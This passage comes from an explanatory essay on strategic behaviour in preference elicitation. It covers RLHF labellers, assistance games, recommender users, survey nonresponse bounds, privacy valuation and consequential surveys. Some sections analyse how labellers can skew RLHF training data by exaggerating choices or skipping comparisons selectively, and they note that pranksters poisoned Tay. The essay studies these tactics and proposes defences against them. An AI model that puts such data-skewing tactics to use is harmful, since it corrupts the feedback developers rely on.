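where *κ*\* is like *κ* but concerns only the best policy. The second term grows with the number of labellers unless each of them answers more questions. To keep it constant while doubling the number of labellers, the developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

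The first term comes from using medians instead of averages. The proof assumes that the two converge as the number of labellers grows, but they don't when preferences are lopsided. If 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +10, the average is +3.4 but the median stays at −1 however many people take part. The method would then minimise a feature that the group as a whole values. The method suits groups whose preferences are spread fairly evenly around the average, and could badly fail a minority with strong feelings.

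### When labellers can change only which answer they pick

Ordinary RLHF pools all labellers' choices without estimating each labeller's weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained this way has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a labeller at random for each request and choosing as she would.

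If labellers always pick the answer they prefer, each comparison works like a separate vote. When 60% of labellers prefer one answer, the model in effect chooses it 60% of the time. A false vote only makes the labeller's preferred answer less likely, so the process is strategyproof. If each labeller also supplies the same share of the choices on every comparison, the process is equivalent to drawing one labeller's ballot at random.

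Real labellers aren't perfectly consistent, so they can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they naturally would. Suppose ten labellers each make 100 choices between blunt and gentle answers. Nine of them together choose each kind 450 times. The tenth, Tess, thinks blunt answers are better by 1 unit, so she would naturally pick them 73 times. A model trained on these choices will be blunt 52.3% of the time. If Tess picks the blunt answer every time, this rises to 55%. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that labellers in this position always gain by acting as if they cared more than they do.

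Tess may not have done anything wrong, since she may just have been careful. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining a lie as answering throughout as if one had different preferences, so correcting a few slips doesn't count. A developer who sees only the choices can't distinguish such a lie from corrected slips.

Pooling limits the damage one labeller can do. Tess supplies a tenth of the choices, so she can't change the vote on any comparison by more than ten percentage points, whereas Mara's false weight of 10 could outweigh ten other people.

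As with other strategyproof rules, the model can't give proper weight to strong feelings. If nine labellers slightly prefer an answer that greatly harms the tenth, it will choose that answer 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large compared with the best possible outcome. The loss was limited in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because minorities with strong preferences rarely opposed majorities with weak ones. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data still did worse than if the model had chosen at random, as some also did under the policy with the highest total welfare.

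The result on RLHF assumes that the training comparisons resemble the requests the model later receives. It also covers only models that choose between answers with probabilities based on the answers' scores. If a model always gave the highest-scoring answer, one preferred by 52% of labellers would be given every time, so labellers could gain much more by changing which answer scores highest.

### Learning from work that has consequences

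Labellers can lie about which option they prefer without directly losing anything. People lose more by lying in the *assistance games* that Fickinger and colleagues studied, where several people first act on their own behalf while an AI system watches, and the system then acts for all of them.

Suppose an office drinks machine records what three colleagues make for themselves during a trial. It counts each person's most frequent drink as their vote and serves only the winning drink for the next 30 days, breaking ties at random. One colleague always makes coffee, another always makes cocoa, and the third, Dana, values a tea at 6, a coffee at 4 and a cocoa at 0.

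If Dana makes tea, the vote is a three-way tie, and she can expect drinks worth 100 to her over the 30 days. If she poses as a coffee drinker, coffee wins and she gets 120. But she has to make coffee on more than half the days of the trial, and each cup is worth 2 less to her than a cup of tea.

| Length of trial | Coffees she has to make | Cost of posing | Gain from posing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
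| 1 day | 1 | 2 | 20 | Pose |
| 10 days | 6 | 12 | 20 | Pose |
| 20 days | 11 | 22 | 20 | Be honest |

No other choices by her colleagues would let her gain more than 20, so with a 20-day trial she does best to make tea whatever they do. Fickinger and colleagues proved a much more cautious general guarantee for this kind of vote. It allows for a lie that gains the full value of 30 days of tea, and would require a trial of more than 180 days.

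Fickinger and colleagues also worked out how much weight on the direct results of their own actions, relative to the system's later action, is enough to keep people honest under any rule. It has to exceed

*M*/*γ*,

where *M* is the most that any single action can be worth and *γ* is the smallest gap between someone's best action and a worse one. A person who is almost indifferent between two options can fake a preference at almost no cost, so the required weight can be enormous. In one of their simulations, a strategic person became honest only when the weight was above about 100.

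Even when people choose honestly, their choices reveal only their favourites. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would choose it for herself, so the system never learns that both quite like it.

Fickinger and colleagues' solution is to let people take turns choosing and to reward each person only for options she hasn't chosen before. Someone who prefers to get good things early will then work down her list from best to worst. An option gets one point for being a first choice, 1/2 for a second choice and 1/3 for a third choice. Half the time, the system picks an option with probability proportional to its points. The other half, it stops early and picks completely at random. In this example it would choose the compromise only about 30% of the time. In return, the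 method has a worst-case guarantee. With *M* options, the best possible total value is never more than roughly √(*M* log *M*) times what the method achieves on average.

Fickinger and colleagues illustrate why consequences matter with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because offensive messages there would have had consequences for the senders. That is plausible, but people also hide honest opinions at work, so Dana's tea is reliable evidence of her taste only if she doesn't mind colleagues seeing her drink it.

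People can also hide their preferences by deliberately choosing slightly worse options. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) illustrates this technique with a radar that hides its limits from an adversary.

### Listeners who train their music player

Clicks and listening times usually have direct consequences too, since someone who skips a song she likes doesn't get to hear it. But they also influence what the system recommends next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people take this into account. The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657 of them, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

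Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The researchers told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest neither. The songs were random throughout, so any differences in behaviour came from what people had been told.

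Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered. Cen and colleagues describe this as a 1.9-fold difference, though the ratio of the two averages is about 1.8. The first group used them on about three more songs than the uninformed group, and the second on about three fewer. Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped more songs within five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm faster.

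Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that behaviour also changed in ways the instructions hadn't mentioned. For example, people told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes. But the information had about the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations. If they had responded to it only to improve their own recommendations, it should have affected those who expected them more.

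The experiment mostly recorded people telling the algorithm more. Evidence of withholding comes from a survey afterwards, which asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% didn't, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely.

Some participants said they don't press "like" on songs they enjoy, because they don't want a feed full of similar ones. Others browse privately, keep several accounts or play music they dislike to confuse the algorithm. One wrote, "I try to be purposefully unpredictable". Most of these people expected the system to infer too much from a true answer, and weren't afraid of higher prices or a lost vote.

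This makes it hard for companies to compare algorithms. If users give more likes under a new algorithm, they may prefer its recommendations, or they may be working harder to correct them.

### How far ahead users have to plan

Steering an algorithm can mean giving up something now for better recommendations later. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out when this is worthwhile for users who find it hard to stop once they start. In the model, a user decides deliberately whether to start an item, but impulse determines how long she continues. The algorithm is designed to keep her engaged for as long as possible.

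Suppose someone at work wants calm music. A calm playlist is worth 10 to her and keeps her listening for 20 minutes. A pop playlist is worth 8, because it distracts her, but keeps her listening for 40 minutes. Many other users do prefer pop, so the algorithm recommends it by default. If she always accepts, the algorithm keeps recommending pop. If she refuses pop, she gets nothing this time, but the algorithm learns that she is a different kind of user and switches to calm music.

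If *γ* is her discount factor from one recommendation to the next, refusing is worth 10*γ*/(1 − *γ*) to her and accepting is worth 8/(1 − *γ*), so she should refuse only if *γ* is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), which has to be longer than

*r*ᵦ/(*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ),

where *r*ᵦ is the value of the better item and *r*ₐ the value of the tempting one. Here the threshold is five recommendations. If pop were worth 9, it would be ten, and if pop were worth only 5, it would be two. Users who don't look far enough ahead end up serving the algorithm's goal, even though they could have changed its behaviour.

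A "not interested" button helps her, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 1. She can press it and still play the pop playlist just under half the time. Pop then keeps her listening for less than 20 minutes on average, so the algorithm does better by offering her calm music. Her required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5 recommendations because she no longer has to give up all the pop music to get calm music recommended.

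In the model, users know what they want, and the algorithm has correct information about how each kind of user behaves. Real users have to guess how the algorithm will treat a refusal. Someone who closes the app because her train has arrived may also send the same signal as someone who dislikes the song.

### Letting people skip comparisons

A labeller who can't decide between two answers should be able to say so, since forcing her to choose only adds noise. But skipping also lets labellers distort the result without giving any false answers. Suppose Tess picks the blunt answer whenever she prefers it, and skips the 27 comparisons where she prefers the gentle one. The effect depends on how the developer treats skipped comparisons.

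| What Tess does | How the developer counts her answers | Share of choices for blunt answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything honestly | As given | 52.3% |
| Skips 27 comparisons | Ignores the skipped ones | 53.8% |
| Skips 27 comparisons | Counts each as half a choice for each side | 53.7% |
| Skips 27 comparisons | Scales up the rest so that every labeller counts equally | 55.0% |
| Always picks the blunt answer | As given | 55.0% |

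Giving every labeller equal weight makes selective skipping as effective as lying, even though it seems fair. Ignoring the skipped comparisons at least reduces Tess's influence.

Skipping can also increase a labeller's influence over the subjects she cares about. Suppose ten labellers each answer 100 comparisons, half about medical advice and half about recipes. Each supplies 10% of the medical choices. If one of them skips every recipe and the software gives her a medical question instead, her share rises to 18%. This could be useful if she skips recipes because she knows more about medicine, but it would also help someone who wants to promote a particular treatment.

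Neither analysis of RLHF covers these possibilities. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, every labeller answers a fixed set of comparisons, so she can't affect how much they reveal about her. If she could skip some, she could increase *κ*, which would weaken the limit on what she can gain by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result on RLHF assumes that a labeller's share of the choices doesn't depend on her preferences, which selective skipping would violate. Shirali does analyse a form of abstaining, but users in that model refuse to engage because they want the algorithm to understand them.

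A developer that allows skipping can limit the damage by assigning the comparisons itself and not replacing the ones people skip. It can also show labellers some skipped pairs again later, mixed in with new ones. Someone who couldn't judge a pair the first time will probably skip it again, but Tess will sometimes prefer the blunt answer the second time and choose it.

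## Judging how far elicited values can be trusted

Even when questions are well designed, some people don't answer. Suppose a hospital asks 100 nurses whether they favour a new shift system. Sixty answer, and 36 of them are in favour. The hospital can report 60% support only if it assumes that the 40 who didn't answer are split the same way. But if nurses who dislike the plan are afraid to tell the manager who proposed it, most of those 40 may oppose it.

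### What the answers prove on their own

The economist Charles Manski's method is to begin without any assumption about the silent. If all 40 oppose the plan, 36 nurses out of 100 favour it, and if all 40 support it, 76 do. Support is therefore between 36% and 76%. In symbols, it is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*q*,

where *r* is the share of people who answer, *a* is the share of those answers in favour, and *q* is the share of silent people in favour. The survey reveals *r* and *a*, which are both 0.6 here, but *q* could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is always as wide as the share of people who are silent.

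A majority needs 51 nurses, so at least 15 of the 40 silent ones would have to be in favour. People who know the nurses can discuss whether that is likely, which is easier than discussing a range of 40 percentage points.

The hospital can narrow the range if it knows something about the silent nurses. If between 30% and 60% of them are in favour, total support is between 48% and 60%, which doesn't establish a majority. If the lower limit were 40%, at least 52 nurses would be in favour, which would establish one. Evidence for such a limit has to come from outside the 60 answers, perhaps from an anonymous union ballot on a similar plan.

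These ranges assume that everyone who answered told the truth. If up to five of the answers on each side might be false, the range without assumptions widens to 31–81%.

### Why more answers don't help

Suppose that 48 of the 100 nurses really favour the plan. Then three-quarters of its supporters answered (36 of 48), but fewer than half of its opponents did (24 of 52). If a large hospital chain asked 100,000 nurses who behaved in the same way, about 60,000 would answer and 60% of them would be in favour. That estimate would be very precise, but still 12 percentage points too high.

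Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls*, measure both sources of error together. They estimate support by the midpoint of the possible range, and define the *total margin of error* as the square root of the largest possible average squared error. If the share of silent people in favour lies within a range of width *w*, and *n* people answer, the total margin is

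½√(*r*²/*n* + (1 − *r*)²*w*²).

Only the first term shrinks as more people answer. If the chain has no information about the people who did not answer, *w* is 1. With 60 answers the margin is 20.4 percentage points, and with 60,000 it is 20.0.

Dominitz and Manski applied this to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 of them, about 1.4%, took part. Among those who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump. The table shows how the estimate depends on what one assumes about everyone else.

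| Assumption about people who didn't take part | Estimate for Trump | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Same preferences as those who did | 54.4% | 1.3 points |
| Trump's support is up to 10 points lower | 49.5% | 5.1 points |
| Between 30% and 70% support Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 points |
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 points |

The usual margin of error for a poll of this size is 2.5 points, about twice the figure in the first row, because it is meant to cover 95% of samples. It doesn't account for silent voters. The last row is too pessimistic for most purposes, since it allows for all the silent voters supporting one candidate, which nobody seriously thinks might happen. But a modest assumption about how they would vote is enough to remove Trump's lead.

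A very small difference in willingness to answer can make a very large survey inaccurate. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, gives an example from the 2016 presidential election in which 2.3 million answers are no more informative than a random sample of about 400. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias &lt;&lt; Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) explains that this can happen if the probability of answering is just 0.001 lower for Trump's supporters than for other people. This gap matters because 2.3 million is only about 1% of eligible voters. If 0.95% of his supporters answer and 1.05% of an equally large group of other voters do, the survey puts his support at 47.5% instead of 50%. A random sample of 400 typically misses by about as much. Meng and co-authors later found that large, unrepresentative surveys had significantly overestimated COVID-19 vaccination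 in the United States.

Pollsters often try to correct for silence by *weighting*, which gives more influence to answers from groups that rarely respond. If few night nurses answer, the hospital can count each of their answers more heavily. This works only if the night nurses who answered resemble those who didn't. If opponents on every shift are keeping quiet, weighting by shift won't correct for their missing answers. Dominitz and Manski conclude that weighting is useless when nothing is known about the people who didn't answer, although knowing more about some groups than others can narrow the range of possible results.

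Reaching people who didn't answer the first time is more useful. If an outside interviewer persuades 20 of the 40 silent nurses to answer, the range shrinks from 40 points to 20. But a higher response rate doesn't guarantee a better estimate. If the 12 silent supporters answered and no opponents did, 48 of the 72 answers would be in favour, and apparent support would rise from 60% to 67%, further from the true 48%. Lin and Strulov-Shlain describe a similar problem with cookie banners, where maximising the share of visitors who consent to tracking can make the resulting data less representative.

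### Making a decision despite the gaps

An elicitor can sometimes identify the winner without knowing the exact level of support. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) uses two terms that it credits to Konczak and Lang. A *possible winner* is an option that wins under at least one way of filling in the missing answers, and a *necessary winner* is one that wins under all of them. With 40 nurses silent, both the new shift system and the old one are possible winners. If only ten had been silent, the new system would have been a necessary winner, because its 36 votes would beat the old system's 24 even if all ten silent nurses preferred the old one.

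*Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) notes that there may be no necessary winner. The elicitor can then choose by *minimax regret*. An option's regret is how much worse it is than the best alternative once the missing answers are filled in. The elicitor finds each option's greatest possible regret and chooses the option for which it is smallest.

For example, a ward with five nurses has to choose early shifts, late shifts or a mixture. Each nurse rates the options from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total should win. Four nurses have answered, but Nadia hasn't. Her colleagues know that she has family commitments at one end of the day, but not which end, so she could need either early or late shifts. She would rate the shifts she needs 10, the opposite shifts 0 and a mixture 6.

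| | Total from the other four | Total if Nadia needs early shifts | Total if Nadia needs late shifts | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| Late | 18 | 18 | 28 | 12 |
| Mixed | 17 | 23 | 23 | 7 |

Early and late shifts are both possible winners, but neither is a necessary winner. Mixed shifts can't win no matter what Nadia needs, but they minimise the maximum regret because they are never far behind the winner.

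Minimax regret does not depend on how likely each case is. If the ward is 90% sure that Nadia needs early shifts, choosing early has an average regret of 0.8, compared with 6.8 for mixed. The method makes most sense when nobody has a good basis for estimating that probability.

Partial elicitation also gives power to whoever decides what to ask. A manager who wanted mixed shifts could get them by not asking Nadia, since any honest answer from her would rule them out. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) studies this manipulation in voting rules that use minimax regret to handle partial answers. It finds that for all the common rules it considers, a computer can efficiently find which questions would produce the result the elicitor wants. Participants should therefore be able to see what the elicitor chose not to ask.

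### Testing for strategic silence

Bounds show how much missing answers could distort the results, but not why the answers are missing. To test whether people are withholding strategically, an elicitor can randomly vary who will see their answers.

Suppose the hospital divides 200 nurses at random into two groups of 100. It tells one group that the manager will read their answers, and the other that only an outside researcher will. Both statements have to be true. In the first group, 60 answer and 36 are in favour. In the second, 80 answer and 40 are in favour. The second group has 20 more answers, 4 in favour and 16 against, which suggests that the manager mainly silences opponents. The range of possible support also narrows to 40–60%.

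With groups this small, chance could easily change the difference in response rates by 12 points in either direction, so the 20-point difference is probably real, but the split of 4 to 16 is much less certain. The split also assumes that confidentiality affects only whether nurses answer. If some nurses told the manager yes but would have told the researcher no, the comparison mixes withholding with misreporting.

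Another test is whether the people an incentive audit has identified as having the most to lose by answering respond less often than others. If the new system would cost night nurses their extra pay, and they fear reprisals for objecting, their response rate should be lower than that of day nurses. A lower rate is weaker evidence than a randomised test would provide, because night nurses may also miss the survey if they are asleep when it arrives.

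### Privacy for its own sake and for its effects

People may value privacy even when they gain nothing by withholding information. Lin (2022), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, designed an experiment to separate this *intrinsic* preference from the *instrumental* one, which comes from how the recipient will use the information.

Participants first completed what appeared to be an ordinary market research survey about themselves and their plans to buy digital devices. Lin asked only afterwards whether they would share each answer with a smartwatch manufacturer. Lin could therefore see the answers people refused to share, which an elicitor normally can't. The analysis covered 2,583 people.

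Most participants could win a gift card, and each item they shared raised their chance by one percentage point. In one version, their chance depended only on how many items they shared. In the other, it also rose if their answers showed a high income or plans to buy a device, and fell if their answers showed the opposite. Refusals in the first version measure the intrinsic preference, and the difference in refusals between the versions measures the instrumental one.

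The table shows results from the first version. Lin estimated the dollar values with a statistical model.

| Item | Shared without payment | Shared for about 33 cents on average | Average value of keeping it private | Payment needed for 97.5% of people to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 70% | $0.14 | $2.19 |
| Purchase plans | 43% | 54% | $1.83 | $5.08 |
| Income | 36% | 56% | $1.87 | $3.82 |
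| Number of children | 29% | 53% | $2.37 | $4.31 |

The averages are small, but a company that wanted nearly everyone's data would have to pay much more. For a full demographic profile, Lin put the average at $10.34 and the price of reaching 97.5% of people at $29.72.

When the payment depended on the answers, people with no plans to buy a device became less willing to say so, as the usual theory of strategic silence predicts. Participants then looked keener to buy in the shared data than they were, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.065).

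The income data that participants shared showed no significant bias. Richer participants could earn more by revealing their income, but they also cared more about keeping it private for its own sake, and the two motives roughly cancelled out. Refusals can therefore be spread evenly across rich and poor even when some people refuse strategically. A company can also infer less from a refusal than the unravelling argument suggests. In Lin's simulations, a company that used refusals to set prices gained only slightly, because the people who refused differed so much from one another.

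The experiment probably understates how much the public values privacy. Its participants had joined a survey panel, and about 18% of those who started the experiment left before the request to share. Lin attributes most of these departures to boredom with the smartwatch questions. The manufacturer was also fictitious, so participants had little reason to worry about future dealings with it. People deciding what to tell an employer would have more at stake.

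### When survey respondents have reason to be honest

Varying the consequences of an answer can reveal misreporting as well as silence. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2011) comment on their influential 2007 paper about when consequences encourage honesty. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, draw four conditions from that paper which together make honesty a respondent's best strategy:

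- she cares about the outcome;
- the authority can make people pay if the project goes ahead;
- the question asks for a yes or no on a single project;
- more yes answers never make the project less likely, and sometimes make it more likely.

When a yes-or-no question asks whether someone would pay a stated price for a project, a false answer can only help the option she likes less, as in a majority vote between two options. Carson and Groves point out that with three options, someone who thinks her favourite has little chance may choose the status quo to keep out the option she likes least. Yes-or-no questions avoid this, but each answer shows only whether the project is worth more to the respondent than the stated price, so a survey needs many respondents and several prices.

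Vossler and colleagues tested the theory with 220 people in Quebec, who voted on 12 tree-planting projects at personal costs of C$10 to C$75. In the clearest of three versions with real payments, a die roll selected one project, which went ahead with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. If it did, everyone in the session paid. In a fourth version nobody paid, but the researchers said they would pass the results to a government agency.

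For a typical project, people facing real payments were willing to pay C$45.05 on average, while those in the fourth group said they would pay C$59.63, or 32% more. This gap depended on whether people thought their answers mattered. Of the 55 people in the fourth group, 30 thought the authorities would take their choices into account at least moderately, and the answers of these 30 did not differ significantly from those of people who had to pay.

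With only 30 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also measured beliefs about influence instead of assigning them at random, so people who thought their answers mattered may have differed in other ways. However, a review by Rondeau and Vossler (2024), *Incentive compatibility and respondent beliefs*, supports the general finding. It reports that what a survey tells people can significantly change whether they think their answers matter, and that accounting for these beliefs can make the results more valid.

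Quality Assurance Magazine describes Penn and Hu's larger analysis of earlier research, in which stressing the importance of honest answers reduced the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 95%. Carson and Groves would interpret such figures cautiously, because they argue that many experiments on this gap compare real payments with questions that have no consequences, which reveals little about surveys that do influence decisions.

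They also warn against assuming that every real payment shows a person's true value. Suppose people say they would give $30 to a wildlife fund but later give $10. The $30 may be too high, because saying yes costs nothing and encourages someone to set up the fund, and the $10 may be too low, because people free-ride. The true value probably lies in between. An elicitor who compares answers with costly choices should use choices that reward honesty, such as a binding vote in which everyone pays if the project wins.

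Choices with real consequences can also provide information about people who never answered. If the hospital lets all 100 nurses choose between the old and new systems for a month, it can count how many of the 40 who didn't answer pick each one. But a nurse who expects the hospital to make her choice permanent may choose strategically too.

### What the tests can't tell apart

Several explanations of silence predict the same result in any single test. The table shows what the hospital might expect if all the silent nurses were silent for the same reason.

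| Reason for silence | An outside researcher reads the answers instead of the manager | The manager still reads them, but will use them to set each nurse's shifts | The hospital pays for answers | The question becomes clearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | More answers | More from those who would gain, fewer from those who would lose | More only if the payment exceeds what silence is worth | Little change |
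| Privacy for its own sake | More answers | Little change | More answers | Little change |
| Indifference | Little change | More answers | More answers | Perhaps more, because answering is easier |
| Confusion | Little change | Hard to predict | More answers, some of them guesses | More answers |

Changing who receives the answers can't distinguish strategic withholding from a taste for privacy. Lin's method is better for this because it keeps the recipient the same and changes only how the information is used. Payments may attract indifferent people who answer at random, which would raise the response rate without showing what those people want.

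Confusion is the hardest to separate from strategy, since explaining the consequences of an answer can also confuse people. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied a widely used payment rule meant to make honesty the best strategy for people reporting how likely something is. Both the researchers and the participants knew the correct probability. Clear information about the payments made false reports more common. An earlier version of the paper reported an error rate of more than 40% with this information, and found that only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. An elicitor who saw answers change after explaining the incentives might have wrongly concluded that people had discovered a profitable lie.

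Asking people directly whether they voted strategically has limits too. Vossler and colleagues asked participants whether they had considered how others might vote. A quarter of those who faced real payments under an unexplained rule said that thinking about others' votes had affected at least one of their own. But they might have been trying to be fair to others, which isn't strategic in the usual sense.

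Combining tests helps, but the results still describe groups. If confidentiality raises the response rate from 60% to 80%, the hospital learns that about a fifth of nurses hold back from the manager, but not which ones, so it shouldn't treat any particular nurse's silence as opposition.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge an elicitation only if its report gives them enough information to redo the calculations. Dominitz and Manski criticise press coverage of another New York Times poll, from May 2024, in which about 1% of the voters pollsters tried to reach took part. The newspaper reported Trump's lead in five key states in the headline, but gave the response rate only near the end of the article and did not discuss how it might affect the result. Dominitz and Manski want pollsters to publish the total margin of error as standard.

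The table uses the original survey of 100 nurses to show what a report should include. The hospital should leave out any breakdown that would identify individuals, such as the answers of a ward's only two night nurses.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| How many people the elicitor invited, how it chose them, and how many answered each question | All 100 nurses invited; 60 answered |
| The exact question, and what people knew about who would see the answers and how they would affect the decision | "Do you favour the new shift system?" The manager would read named answers before deciding |
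| Who had reason to hold back | Opponents worried about their relationship with the manager |
| The result without assumptions about the silent | Between 36% and 76% in favour |
| Any narrower range, and the evidence for it | Between 48% and 60%, if 30% to 60% of the silent are in favour, as in a recent union ballot |
| What would change the conclusion | A majority needs at least 15 of the 40 silent nurses |
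| How the elicitor counted blanks and combined answers, and when it chose these rules | Blanks reported separately; simple majority; both fixed before the survey |
| Any weighting, or random noise added for privacy | None |
| Every test for withholding, including those that found nothing | None, so the reasons for silence are unknown |
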